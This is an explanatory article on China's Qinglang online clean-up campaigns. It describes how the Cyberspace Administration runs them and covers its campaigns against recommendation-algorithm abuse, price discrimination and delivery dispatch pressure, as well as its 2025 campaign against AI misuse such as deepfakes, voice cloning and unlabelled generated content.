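# Qinglang (清朗, "Clear and Bright"): China's online clean-up campaigns against algorithm abuse and AI misuse

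## What a Qinglang campaign is and how it runs

Qinglang (清朗, "Clear and Bright") is a series of time-limited campaigns by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, against online content and services that it considers harmful. For each "special campaign" (专项行动), the CAC issues a notice listing problems, and over the next few months its local offices and the internet platforms must find those problems, act on them and report what they did. Each campaign's title follows the series name and a dot, as in 清朗·整治AI技术滥用, the 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI. Most of the campaigns do not concern AI. The CAC developed its procedure in campaigns against rumours, fan quarrels and fake accounts, and later applied it to recommendation algorithms (from 2021) and AI products (in 2025 and 2026).

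### One office, two names

The CAC is one body with a state name, the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室), and a Party name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission (中央网信办 for short). CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes the state name as the Party office's "public regulatory-body name". Zhuang Rongwen (庄荣文) is director under both names. The byline of his article in the Party journal *Qiushi*, *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民* (庄, 2026), lists both directorships and a third title, deputy head of the Party's propaganda department.

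The CAC issues regulations under its state name, often next to the signatures of ministers, and campaign notices under its Party name. It addresses the notices to the cyberspace offices of the provincial Party committees. The 2022 notice on algorithms, translated in DigiChina's *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action* (2022), follows this practice, which was unchanged in June 2026. A Qinglang campaign is therefore formally an order from a Party office to the Party offices below it. Companies are not among the addressees, although they do most of the work.

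### From 2016 to a yearly list

The CAC first used the name in 2016 for a group of campaigns on subjects such as children's apps, cloud storage and website directories. Hebei province used it for a local campaign in 2019. The CAC resumed the national series in May 2020 with a single eight-month campaign and has run the series every year since.

From 2021 the regulator also announced each year's campaigns in advance: eight in 2021, ten in 2022, nine in 2023, ten in 2024 and eight in 2025. Campaigns for the Spring Festival and the school summer holidays return almost every year, while the others address the regulator's concerns at the time. According to China Daily, the CAC's 2025 plans, presented on 21 February that year, made AI misuse a central focus, alongside misinformation from influencers, malicious marketing in short videos, rumours that damage businesses, and the protection of minors.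 The CAC's notices for 2026 also refer to an overall arrangement for the year's series.

The CAC can run more campaigns in a year than it plans. At a press conference on 28 March 2023, a CAC official counted 13 campaigns for 2022, three more than the plan. According to the official, that year's campaigns removed more than 54.3 million pieces of illegal or harmful information and led to action against more than 6.8 million accounts. They also took down over 2,890 apps and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one), 260,000 groups and forums and 7,300 websites. These figures measure enforcement, and without an estimate of how much such material there was before and after, they are little evidence of whether the internet became any cleaner.

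Zhuang writes that profit and social causes lie behind much online disorder, and that it is stubborn and easily returns where conditions favour it. This reasonably explains why the same subjects keep reappearing on the list, and it suggests the regulator recognises that one campaign of two or three months is not enough.

### Fan clubs and negative emotions

In June 2021 the CAC launched a Qinglang campaign against "fan circles" (饭圈), the organised fan clubs that post, vote and spend in bulk for a star and feud with the fans of rivals. By early August it had removed more than 150,000 items, penalised over 4,000 accounts and closed more than 1,300 groups. On 24 August the microblog platform Weibo barred the studio of the actress Zhao Liying from posting for 15 days for mismanagement, a day after it had banned several of her fan club's accounts for feuding. Three days later the CAC ordered platforms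 to abolish their celebrity rankings, a product feature that fan clubs spent money and effort competing over. The regulator was therefore using Qinglang to change how services work, as well as to delete content, long before it ran a campaign on AI.

The campaign of 22 September 2025 was aimed at something much vaguer, the "malicious incitement of negative emotions". It ran for two months and covered social media, short video and live streaming. Newsgd's *China's cyberspace regulator launches campaign targeting malicious incitement of negative sentiments* reports that inspections included rankings, recommendations and the comments that scroll across a video. The CAC named four targets: extreme antagonism between groups, panic and anxiety, online violence, and exaggerated pessimism.

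Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online* reports that within a week, platforms had banned four influencers with tens of millions of followers each. One had sorted consumers into "Apple people" and "Android people", and another sold expensive advice on university admission. In an online commentary on the campaign, the state broadcaster CCTV counted remarks such as "all men are alike" under a post about a domestic quarrel as incitement of group antagonism. Global Voices also connects the campaign with the removal of several video bloggers who documented living frugally without regular work ("lying flat"), but that link is weaker because the platforms removed them weeks before the announcement and cited only "content violations".

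Critics questioned the concept itself. China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, asked how anyone is to tell ordinary negativity from the incitement of it. Wang (2025), in *Beijing’s War on ‘Negative Energy’*, argues that the CAC had redefined frustration over youth unemployment, gender conflict and social anxiety as a threat to national security. Simon Luo, a professor of public policy in Singapore, told the BBC that the campaign might deepen young people's pessimism, because the causes of that pessimism are economic. The first objection matters most for Qinglang campaigns in general. When the CAC leaves a term undefined, the platforms' moderators have to interpret it, and a platform that expects punishment for leaving too much online has little reason to keep a doubtful post up. Jiang (2026), in *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*, lists negative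 sentiment again among the targets of the next Spring Festival campaign.

### A campaign step by step

A Qinglang campaign gives a role to each group in the general model Xi Jinping described in 2018: Party committees lead, the government manages, companies carry out their responsibilities, society supervises and users discipline themselves. *源清流清乾坤朗* (2026), a review in the CAC's magazine 中国网信, quotes his description.

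A campaign begins with a central notice. For example, 中央网信办's *关于开展“清朗·整治账号名称信息乱象”专项行动的通知* (2026) opened a three-month campaign on the names and profiles of user accounts. It targets impersonation, false professional identity, forbidden content in profiles, and the trade in fake followers and verification badges. Its examples include accounts that put "service centre" after a place name to look like a government office, people who pose in police or medical uniform, and accounts that copy a patient's treatment videos to collect donations. These entries are specific enough for a moderator to use as a checklist, unlike a vague category such as "negative emotions".

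Local offices then supervise the platforms in their own territories, so the offices in the few places where the large companies are headquartered do much of the work. The offices' methods vary. In the 2026 campaign on AI applications, according to 新华社's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), the Beijing office combined self-inspection by platforms with routine patrols, technical screening and the checking of leads, while Jiangsu opened its own reporting window.

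Then the platforms search their own services. In the account-name campaign, 中央网信办 also wanted them to verify professional qualifications better and keep checking that an account's name matches what its owner does. A user who has not yet proved a qualification first gets a reminder. The platform treats impersonators and similar offenders more severely, by setting a deadline for correction, muting the account, limiting its reach or closing it. Platforms with serious problems face penalties from the regulator.

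The public also plays a part by reporting problems. When 中央网信办 (2026) announced a four-month, two-phase campaign to protect minors, it invited people to submit reports at the national portal, 12377.cn. Such reports come in all year. *今年8月全国受理网络举报1797.2万件* (王, 2026) puts the total for August 2026 at 17.97 million, of which platforms received 16.67 million, or about 93 per cent. The CAC's own reporting centre received 744,000.

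Finally, the regulator publishes the results as a tally and a set of "typical cases" (典型案例), short accounts of what an offender did and what penalty followed. The cases serve as a warning and show platforms how the regulator interprets its own list. Dated headlines on DoNews, a technology news site, show this process for a two-month campaign against abusive tipping in live streams, which the CAC announced on 28 October 2025. On 26 November it publicised cases of vulgar group broadcasts that coaxed viewers into tipping, with the accounts already muted or banned. On 3 December, before the two months were up, it reported action against more than 73,000 live-stream rooms.

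The CAC can also publicize cases after a campaign's scheduled end. Xinhua's *China launches crackdown on online defamation, extortion targeting businesses* (2025) reported that the CAC launched a two-month campaign against the defamation and extortion of businesses on 22 May 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China released second batch of typical cases* dates the second batch to 11 September, about seven weeks after the two months ended. The end date in a notice perhaps marks the end of the intensive phase.

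Very few of the penalties are fines. According to MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026), local branches of the CAC summoned 5,811 websites and platforms for talks, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators in 2025. These totals include data protection as well as content, yet they are small compared with the 73,000 live-stream rooms in a single campaign. The regulator puts pressure on a few thousand companies, which then punish millions of users.

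### Campaigns, rules, filings and police work

A campaign notice sets priorities for a fixed period and relies on existing rules for its legal basis, unlike a regulation, which has its own articles, an effective date and no expiry. In the campaign for minors, for instance, 中央网信办 told local offices to check what platforms recommend against an existing classification of information that may harm children. The distinction is less clear in practice. The abolition of celebrity rankings in 2021 came out of a campaign but had no end date, and "exaggerated pessimism", which a campaign has targeted, is not really a settled legal category.

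Campaigns are separate from China's licensing duties. Some providers must file (备案) their algorithms or AI services with the regulator, which means handing over information about them and, for generative AI, passing a review. This duty depends on the service a company offers and applies year-round. During a campaign, regulators can send inspectors to look for providers that have not filed.

The police also run their own campaigns, which may look very similar from outside. In 2023, the Ministry of Public Security promoted an operation against online rumours by citing example cases and "remarkable" results in closing accounts (JURIST, *China launches another online rumor crackdown*, 2023). The two kinds of campaign rest on different powers. A draft revision of the rules for internet information services assigns enforcement on content to the CAC and the punishment of cybercrime to the police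 (国家互联网信息办公室, 2026). Their work does overlap, and the CAC's summary of the 2016 campaigns included the arrest of more than 17,000 criminal suspects.

### The standing rules on synthetic and generated content

The AI campaigns mostly enforce three sets of rules. The oldest is *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), the deep synthesis provisions, which the CAC (国家互联网信息办公室) issued with the industry and police ministries and which took effect on 10 January 2023. "Deep synthesis" means using algorithms to generate or alter text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes, such as by face-swapping or voice cloning. Providers must put a technical mark in whatever their services produce, and a visible label where the result could mislead the public. Providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and the companies that supply them with the technology, must also file their algorithms under a procedure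 that the CAC created for recommendation algorithms in 2022.

The interim measures on generative AI followed on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses a generative model to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, but not to research or in-house use. Providers are responsible for the lawfulness of their training data and output. If a service can shape opinion or mobilise people, its provider must also pass a security assessment and file. In practice, a company with its own model files it, while a company that builds a product on someone else's filed model goes through a lighter registration (登记) with the local office. By the end of 2025 the CAC had accepted filings for 748 services, 446 of them that year, according to IT之家's *网信办发布2025信息化发展核心数据，6G完成第一阶段技术试验* (2026).

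The Cyberspace Administration of China issued its labelling rules, the *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in March 2025, and they took effect on 1 September. The rules distinguish explicit labels, which a person can see or hear, from implicit labels, which sit in the file's metadata and record that the content is synthetic and which provider made it. The service that generates the content must add both, and the explicit label must remain when a user downloads or exports the file. Platforms that distribute content must check the metadata and tell viewers when a post is, or probably is, AI-generated. App stores must ask developers whether their apps generate synthetic content and check how those apps label it. Users must declare any synthetic content they post, and nobody may remove or forge a label.

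## The campaigns against algorithm abuse

"Algorithm abuse" (算法滥用) is the CAC's term for harmful uses of the algorithms that recommend posts, rank topics, set prices and assign work. The 2022 campaign notice, in DigiChina's translation, tells companies to correct "algorithm abuse and disorder" but does not define it. In practice, the term covers the problems each campaign targets. In 2021 it covered news distribution, and by the end of 2024 it also covered delivery riders' working conditions and hotel prices.

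### From news feeds to delivery work

The first campaign on algorithm abuse was one of the eight that the CAC announced in May 2021. It aimed only to regulate how services use recommendation algorithms to send different news to different groups of readers. That September, nine agencies issued the *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (DigiChina, 2021), which covered algorithms in internet services more generally.

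On 31 December 2021, the CAC and the industry, police and market regulators issued binding provisions on algorithm recommendation, *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), which took effect on 1 March 2022. The provisions define "algorithm recommendation" broadly, so the term covers generated content, personalised feeds, rankings, search results and dispatch decisions.

Providers must tell users that a service uses an algorithm and publish the algorithm's basic principle, purpose and main mechanism. According to 齐鲁晚报's *不得利用算法实施影响网络舆论行为* (2022), they must also offer either a version that ignores the user's personal characteristics or an easy way to switch recommendation off. CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, a translated Chinese article, calls the off switch a world first but also discusses how difficult the rules may be to implement. The provisions forbid charging customers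 unreasonably different prices based on their preferences or buying habits. Providers may not use algorithms to get minors addicted or to show them content that encourages unsafe behaviour. They must also adapt services to older people's needs and watch for fraud.

The provisions also created the filing duty that China's later AI rules refer back to, as Asia Growth Partners' *Algorithmic Recommendation Provisions* explains. The public part of a filing is short. In *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), the entry for NetEase's news notifications gives the algorithm's name and type, the company, the app, a filing number and one sentence explaining that the algorithm picks news based on a user's past clicks and matching tags.

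The 2022 campaign (清朗·2022年算法综合治理) ran from 8 April to early December and aimed mainly to put these provisions into effect. Companies had to file their algorithms, review them against the provisions, and appoint a responsible body and dedicated staff. Joint teams under the CAC inspected some companies on site, checking compliance and "algorithm security capabilities", and local offices could inspect others. The notice also told companies to use algorithms to spread more "positive energy", the Party's term for uplifting and politically welcome content.

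The next campaign started from harms. According to 蔡's *“清朗行动”视角下的算法合规路径与实务参考*, an analysis from the law firm Guantao, four bodies issued the notice for 清朗·网络平台算法典型问题治理 on 12 November 2024: the CAC, the industry and police ministries, and the market regulator. It listed five problems:

- repetitive recommendations that create "information cocoons";
- manipulation of rankings to hype topics;
- the pursuit of profit at the expense of workers in new forms of employment, such as delivery riders;
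- price discrimination against existing customers;
- a lack of algorithm services that are "upward and good" (向上向善), to the detriment of users.

The last item is much vaguer than the others. *Beijing renews crackdown on Chinese tech companies’ use of algorithms* (Li, 2024) reports that the CAC wanted companies to promote "healthy content" and protect children and the elderly.

According to The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues*, companies examined themselves until 31 December, officials verified the results in January, and an in-depth assessment was due by 14 February 2025. An annex to the notice turned the listed problems into a checklist.

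Digital Policy Alert's *Announced CAC special action of clear and bright governance* dates the public announcement of the algorithm campaign to 24 November 2024. None of the five problems in that campaign is about AI-generated content, and the CAC presented its plans for AI misuse only in February 2025. Some legal summaries give November 2024 as the start of the campaign against AI misuse, but that date probably comes from the algorithm campaign.

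### Information cocoons

渠 and 徐 (2026), in *解构“信息茧房”*, trace the term "information cocoon" to the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who used it to describe how similar information keeps flowing back to the same people online. A recommendation system can produce this without anyone intending it. TechNode's *ByteDance’s Douyin reveals algorithm amid government push to tackle online platform issues* (2025) describes the "two-tower" model used by Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. One network converts the app's data about a user into a set of numbers, another does the same for each video, and the closer the two sets are, the more likely the app is to recommend the video. Someone who watches several cat videos to the end will be shown more of them and less of anything else, so their next choices will look like further evidence of an interest in cats.

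The 2024 checklist addresses this through user controls and more varied feeds. According to 蔡, users must be able to skip choosing interests, see and manage their interest tags, and switch off personalisation without losing the service or facing constant pop-ups. After a user taps "not interested", the platform must show less similar content. Platforms must also make feeds more varied by removing near-duplicates and spacing similar items apart. The live-shopping app Diantao's public statement, *点淘算法原理及信息处理情况说明*, mentions such a spacing step but gives no figure for how much variety it adds.

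How much recommendation algorithms contribute to filter bubbles is disputed. Li Liang, a vice president of Douyin, denied in January 2025 that the company's recommendations help to create them. 渠 and 徐 found that personalisation and users' own cognitive biases reinforce each other, and that transparency weakens filter bubbles, partly because it encourages people to look for information themselves. Their findings support giving users better explanations and controls. But the study measured users' perceptions of personalisation and transparency, so it does not show whether a particular change in the code would make anyone's feed more varied.

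### Rankings

A trending list ranks topics by a "heat" score, which the platform calculates from data such as user activity. Anyone who can fake that activity can therefore get a topic onto the list. This is a large part of the business of "water armies" (网络水军), the paid or automated accounts that post and like content on request. The platform itself can also move a topic up or down the list.

The checklist required platforms to publish their ranking factors with examples, improve their detection of abnormal accounts, and keep timestamped logs of each topic's rank and the data behind its score. The logs are the most useful of these to an inspector. If a topic's rank does not match its score, someone has probably intervened, and if a score jumps because of thousands of new accounts, the activity is probably fake.

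The CAC accepts some interventions in rankings. At a forum that one of its bureaus hosted in March 2025, Weibo's chief executive, Wang Gaofei, described how the platform helps "positive energy" topics onto its trending list and gives extra weight to original content that media outlets have tagged. 李, 雷 and 周 (2025), in *今天，我们需要什么样的互联网算法*, report Wang's figure that the number of media-hosted topics in the top ten rose by 90 per cent from the first half of 2024 to the second. Li (2025), in *Cyberspace body criticizes platforms for harming online environment*, reports that six months after the forum, the CAC took action against Weibo because celebrity topics filled the top of the same list. The regulator seems to use "manipulation" to mean intervention for commercial or other unapproved ends.

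### Delivery times and dispatch

On a delivery platform, an algorithm estimates how long each order will take and decides which rider gets it. The estimate is both a promise to the customer and a deadline for the rider. If the system bases its estimates on past deliveries, riders who speed to avoid a fine may cause it to set tighter deadlines. Dispatch rules can add to the pressure. Zhou Yunchuan, who leads a team of riders in Chongqing, told Workers' Daily (*“防疲劳”机制实行一年，安全与增收如何兼顾？*, 2026) that harder-working riders get higher priority and better orders, so many start early and work longer hours to keep their priority.

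When the campaign began, regulators told platforms to find and correct such controls, according to Xinhua's *Chinese authorities tackle algorithmic exploitation of delivery workers* (2024). Platforms can allow more time for deliveries, stop fining riders for lateness, or limit working hours by having the app stop sending orders. These corrections are not interchangeable, because a rider who is no longer fined may still hurry if late deliveries lower a score that affects dispatch.

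### Two prices for one hotel room

The Chinese expression for algorithmic price discrimination is 大数据杀熟, roughly "using big data to fleece regulars". A platform has data on what its customers have bought, how often they compare prices and how they react to discounts. It can use this data to estimate what each customer would pay, then charge more or withhold a coupon.

Suppose Chen, a new customer, and Lin, a long-time user, look at the same room for the same night, at the same moment and in the same app. Chen would pay 360 yuan and Lin would pay 400. The difference alone does not prove a violation. If the room's original price is 400 yuan for both and Chen has a published 40-yuan discount for new customers, the platform has probably done nothing wrong. 蔡's examples of permissible differences include new-customer offers, limited-quantity offers and coupons that the platform hands out at random.

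If the original price is 360 yuan for Chen and 400 for Lin, the platform fails the checklist, which does not allow different original prices for the same product. A less obvious violation would be to show both customers the same original price but withhold a coupon from Lin because a model rates Lin as able to pay, even though both are regular customers who qualify for it. Lin's spending power would still determine the final price. 蔡 regards the main test of whether a targeted discount is discriminatory as whether the platform sorts customers again, by income or spending power, within a group that qualifies for the same offer.

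An inspector would need more than two screenshots, because room prices change by the minute and the accounts may hold different coupons. The inspector would also need the original price at the moment of each request, the breakdown at checkout, the coupon's conditions and the record of who received it. The strongest evidence would come from the pricing system. The inspector could list the data the system uses, then rerun Lin's request with Chen's history. If the price changes when only the history has changed, the history is the cause.

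To fix this, the platform would show both customers the same original price and stop using spending history to decide who gets the coupon. The checklist also requires the platform to publish who can get a coupon and under what conditions, and to tell customers the real reason when they fail to get one. The inspector would then repeat the test, because the platform could otherwise rewrite its coupon page without changing the model.

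### What the platforms changed

Inspectors still found basic failures after the campaign's closing date. MLex's *12 platforms, websites in Shanghai urged to fix algorithm flaws following inspections* (2025) reports that in March 2025 local authorities told 12 services to correct problems such as incomplete management of user tags and undisclosed ranking principles.

The larger platforms mostly announced new user controls and explanations. On 30 March, Douyin launched a website about its algorithms and added a tool that shows users what they have recently viewed and lets them adjust their preferences. Xiaohongshu, a social shopping app, introduced a similar tool and an "Explore More" button. *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms as China Cracks Down* (Dou, 2025) also quotes a CAC official who conceded that some functions did not work well and that recommended content remained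 poor. MLex (2025) reports that Beijing's internet regulator ordered platforms in August to publish the principles behind their algorithms, and that the first group included Douyin, Baidu, Meituan and Didi.

Changes to work and prices came more slowly. In January 2026 the authorities issued a trial "negative list" of forbidden algorithm practices for delivery, ride-hailing, freight, shopping, travel and ticketing platforms. By May, 14 platforms had made 63 improvements and 139 commitments, according to TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026). Workers' Daily reported that Meituan and Taobao's instant-delivery service had dropped fines for lateness, and that JD.com was reducing them. It also reported that all three now showed customers a delivery window, that Meituan planned to test giving riders at least 15 extra minutes in some situations, and that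 Didi had lowered its maximum commission from 29 to 27 per cent.

Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026) reports that the platforms promised not to charge customers different prices for the same product "under identical transaction conditions" on the basis of browsing history, purchasing power or past spending. The effect of this promise depends largely on who decides whether conditions are identical. The CAC complained of "selective rectification" and of platforms that would not act until their competitors did.

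Meituan's limit on working hours is one of the few changes with published figures. The company introduced it nationwide in December 2024, during the campaign's self-examination stage, though the timing does not prove that the campaign caused it. The app reminds riders to rest after eight hours of deliveries and logs them off after twelve. By Meituan's count, 0.54 per cent of riders reach the limit on an average day. One of them, Wan Denghui, had been logged off more than 200 times and told Workers' Daily that life was now less tiring. The limit restricts some riders, but riders average only five to six hours of deliveries a day, and a cap on hours does little to reduce the pressure of each order.

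### Can outsiders check?

Nobody outside the companies can verify any of these announcements. Users can see a new button but not the weights in the model behind it. Douyin's disclosures have the same weakness, because the two models it described are standard designs in the industry and their names do not show what Douyin has set them to maximise.

Accounts of how orders are dispatched differ. Shanghai's market regulator (上海市市场监督管理局) writes in *对市十六届人大四次会议第0607号代表建议的答复* (2026) that, of the four scores Meituan gives its riders, the safety score is the main one to affect dispatch. Zhou, the team leader in Chongqing, believes that hard-working riders get priority. Both could be right about different places or times, but a rider has no way to find out.

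The independent evidence is limited and mostly unfavourable. 王 and 张 (2026), two researchers at the China Research Institute for Science Popularization, found in *“破茧”功能，何以真正破除“信息茧房”* that the cocoon-breaking tools were buried deep in settings menus and little used. Users' feeds narrowed again unless they quickly engaged with the new material. The researchers relied on their own observations and published no measurements, but their account matches the CAC official's remark about functions that did not work well.

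In *新就业形态健康发展视域下平台劳动控制的政治经济学分析*, 刘, 张 and 周 (2026) studied ride-hailing and taxi drivers in four cities. They found that ride-hailing drivers commonly "nurse" their accounts (养号), working in ways meant to preserve the weight the platform gives them, while their pay fails to keep up with their effort. Didi, however, says that distance is now the main factor in dispatch and that the nearest driver gets the great majority of orders. Drivers who knew and believed this would have less reason to nurse an account. The fieldwork may predate Didi's changes, so it cannot disprove the company's claim.

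One reply to the objection is that outsiders do not need the code. 赵 (2025) compares users to car buyers, who have a right to know a car's safety performance and fuel consumption but not how to build the engine. Platforms should likewise disclose their basic rules and the effects on users, but could keep their trade secrets. This limit is sensible, but car buyers can rely on the figures because someone other than the manufacturer can test them. 王 and 张 propose a similar outside check for feeds, in which research institutes, consumer associations or the media would rate how easy the tools are to find and use, then publish a ranking. This would assess the tools better than it would assess the model behind them.

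Another reply is that the regulator can inspect the algorithms even if the public cannot. The market regulator's antitrust guidelines of February 2026 encourage platforms to combine technical checks with human review and to keep full audit records, according to 央视新闻's *算法要透明，平台要尽责* (2026). In July, nine departments called for platforms to open necessary algorithm data to regulators. 第一财经's editorial *加强平台数据、算法等方面监管需要更多“工具”* (2026) calls the 2024–25 campaign clearly effective. But it warns that platforms are substituting "surface compliance" for real change, and it asks for heavier penalties. It cites the 5.179 billion yuan fine that the market regulator imposed on the travel company Ctrip in July 2026, which was for abuse of market dominance and did not result from a Qinglang campaign.

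## What the 2025 campaign treated as misuse of AI

The campaigns against algorithm abuse concerned how platforms rank, price and dispatch. AI-generated content entered the Qinglang series separately, as part of a month-long campaign on short videos. Yang (2023), in *'Deviant' content targeted on video platforms*, dates the campaign notice to 5 December 2023 and reports that its main targets included staged videos and rumours. According to the South China Morning Post's *China’s online censors target short videos, artificial intelligence and ‘pessimism’*, the CAC also prohibited AI-generated videos that invent or manipulate content or illegally use other people's voices or faces. The same campaign covered "the wrong career values", money worship and, for the first time, pessimism.

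In March 2024 the CAC made labelling AI-generated content one of ten tasks for that year's Qinglang campaigns. Platforms had to mark such content, label fiction as fiction and act against accounts that used generative tools for rumours and marketing hype, according to Global Times' *China’s cyberspace regulator launches campaign to oversee AI-generated content* (2024). The CAC did not publish a draft of the detailed labelling rules until that September, according to China Daily's *China proposes new regulation on labeling AI-generated content* (2024).

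On 30 April 2025 the CAC launched a campaign specifically on AI, 清朗·整治AI技术滥用, which was to last three months. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China deployed special campaign* summarises its stated aims as standardising AI services, promoting the orderly development of the industry and protecting citizens' rights. The notice lists thirteen problems, six for the first phase and seven for the second, but gives no general definition of "AI misuse" (AI技术滥用). China IP Law Update's *China Launches Special Campaign to “Clear Up and Rectify the Abuse* translates the list almost in full.

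### Six problems at the source

The first phase applied "source governance" (源头治理), which means acting on models, training data, tools and app listings instead of individual posts. It began with non-compliant products, including those whose providers had skipped filing or registration, those that cloned voices and faces without consent, and those that offered "one-click undressing", which turns an ordinary photo into a fake nude. TechNode's *Shanghai cracks down on illegal AI content on major platforms* (2025) reports that three services in the city received penalties for failing to meet registration requirements.

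The CAC also targeted people who sell such tools or teach others to use them. Its examples were lessons in forging face-swap videos, and advertisements for "speech synthesizers" and "face-changing tools". Weibo dealt with more than 4,800 posts of this kind in the first phase, according to Jiang's *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (2025). OECD's *AI 'Undressing' Technology Fuels Criminal Industry in China* (2026) describes criminals still selling undressing tools and tutorials in online groups a year after the campaign, with thousands of users involved.

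The campaign also targeted two problems inside companies, where outsiders can see little. One was training data that infringed copyright or privacy, came from illegal sources or included falsehoods scraped from the web. A provider was also at fault if it had no routine for checking and cleaning its data. Digital Policy Alert's *Central Cyberspace Affairs Office reports first phase results* says that Tongyi, Alibaba's AI platform, improved its data governance, but this is too general to show what data, if any, Tongyi removed.

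The other internal problem is weak safeguards. The CAC expected companies to match their content review and "intent recognition" (working out from a request what the user is trying to do) to the size of their business. It also criticised social platforms that let outside AI services post automatic replies without knowing much about the services or strictly controlling them. Douyin responded to the campaign by running simulated attacks.

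The fifth problem was missing labels on AI-generated content. Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* recounts that an AI-generated picture of a child trapped under rubble circulated widely after an earthquake in Shigatse, Tibet, in January 2025. The CAC blamed providers that added no label and platforms that failed to detect unlabelled material. The new labelling rules took effect only on 1 September, about a month after the campaign was due to end, so the campaign's work on labelling was partly preparation for them. Shanghai tested the labelling requirements, and Alibaba, Kuaishou and MiniMax worked on labels in metadata.

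The sixth problem concerned registered products that answered questions about medicine or finance, or served minors, without extra checks designed for those uses. The notice gives "AI prescribing", "inducing investment" and "AI hallucinations" (fluent but false output) as examples of what happens without such checks.

### Seven problems of use

In the second phase, the CAC turned to what people make with AI and to the accounts, influencer agencies and platforms that spread it. Several of the cases below happened before or after the campaign, but they are examples of the conduct it covered.

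1. Rumours. A story that went around in 2024 claimed that a 65-year-old fruit seller in Jinan faced a fine of more than 1.4 million yuan for trading without a licence. According to Sixth Tone's *Death, Bans, and Fines* (2025), a media company in Changsha had invented it with AI tools to attract clicks, and police detained two employees for three days.
2. False information. This covers half-true montages, old news with a new date, and pseudo-scientific claims about finance, education, law or medicine. Caixin's *China Targets AI-Generated Misinformation, Illegal Stock Tips in New Cleanup* (2025) reports action that December against accounts that fabricated policies and illegally promoted stocks.
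3. Sexual and vulgar content. The fake nudes from undressing tools belong here. So do suggestive cartoons, "dirty jokes", gore and pictures of distorted bodies or surreal monsters.
4. Impersonation. In November 2025 the actress Wen Zhengrong seemed to be hosting three live streams at once, in different outfits and selling different products. Merchants had copied her face and voice, as Jiang (2025), in *China moves against AI-generated misleading marketing content*, describes.
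5. Water armies. AI can run accounts in bulk so that they resemble real people, and it can write their posts. OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Campaigns Harm Chinese Companies* (2026) reports that criminal groups mass-produced smear articles about Xiaomi, Li Auto and Huawei, and that police shut down over 8,000 accounts.
6. Non-compliant services. The CAC listed counterfeit AI apps, chat companions that produce sexual dialogue, and writing tools that expand a trending topic into an article. In March 2025 a user named Xu had an app's AI feature write a story about a celebrity who had gambled away a fortune abroad. Xu received eight days' detention. The campaign notice would also put the writing tool in question.
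7. Harm to minors. The notice covers apps that encourage addiction and harmful material that appears in "minor mode", the restricted setting for children. A companion chatbot that kept pressing a child to go on talking would probably qualify.

### An omission and an act under one name

The 2025 campaign used "misuse" more broadly than usual, to cover both doing something wrong with an AI tool and a provider's failure to do something required of it. Under this definition, a company misuses AI if it offers even a harmless recipe chatbot to the public without completing the required procedure. A fraudster who clones a voice to ask someone's parents for money also misuses AI, even if the voice tool has been through every procedure.

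The regulator has a practical reason for combining them. The fake Wen Zhengrong streams involved someone who built the cloning tool, perhaps someone who sold a tutorial, a merchant who made the videos, and a platform that carried them without a label. The notice covers each under a different heading. Deleting the streams would leave the tool available to other merchants, and shutting down the tool would not remove copies already online.

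Private law covers less of this chain. Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025) summarises cases on cloned voices and swapped faces that the Supreme People's Court published in June 2025. Using an AI-generated voice commercially without permission may violate the speaker's rights if listeners can identify them. This gives Wen a claim over her voice, but no one can sue over an unfiled chatbot if it has harmed no one.

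However, the combined term makes the results harder to interpret. A count of non-compliant products may include both undressing apps and recipe chatbots, so a large total could mean that regulators removed many dangerous tools or that they found many incomplete registrations.

### Resurrection, divination and honest mistakes

The CAC left others to judge whether some of the practices in its notice count as misuse. "Resurrecting" the dead, for example, is misuse only if it is "improper". OECD's *Unauthorized AI 'Resurrection' of Deceased Celebrities Sparks Legal and Ethical Backlash* (2024) reports that in March 2024 the families of the entertainers Qiao Renliang and Godfrey Gao demanded the removal of videos in which strangers had used AI to revive the two men. China Daily's *Chinese mourners turn to AI avatars to reconnect with departed* (2025), by contrast, describes a man in Tianjin who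 talks to an avatar of his late grandfather. The avatar tells him that his grandfather is well and playing chess.

Family consent separates these two cases quite well, and it fits the Civil Code, which lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue over the use of that person's likeness. It works less well when relatives disagree or when the dead person would have hated the idea. It also doesn't settle what a seller may do with the data. TechNode's *Online merchants offer AI-driven services to resurrect loved ones, raising data concerns* (2024) found merchants offering one-minute videos made from a single photo for 100 yuan. A merchant has no obvious way of knowing whether the customer is a relative or a fraudster. Cheng (2025), in *The law of digital afterlife*, regards China as the place where this technology and its sale are most advanced, so the question has practical importance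 there.

AI fortune-telling is a different problem because the technology contributes little to the offence. The notice lists it under false information, as a way to deceive people and spread superstition. Chinese internet rules prohibited promoting superstition long before chatbots existed. A fortune-teller who charges for a reading and claims that the AI can see the future is clearly deceiving the customer. A student who asks a chatbot for a horoscope as a joke deceives nobody, but a platform may find it easier to block the word "divination" than to distinguish the two cases.

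The notice seems not to cover people who pass on a model's mistake in good faith, because it targets the use of AI's errors to guide opinion "maliciously". One of the regulator's own examples makes this less certain. In February 2025 several accounts claimed that 5.2 per cent of Chinese people born in the 1980s had died by 2024, and they cited the national census, whose data stopped at 2020. The state broadcaster CCTV thought the figure probably came from an "AI computation error". Police detained three people as the source of the rumour and warned six more for spreading it.

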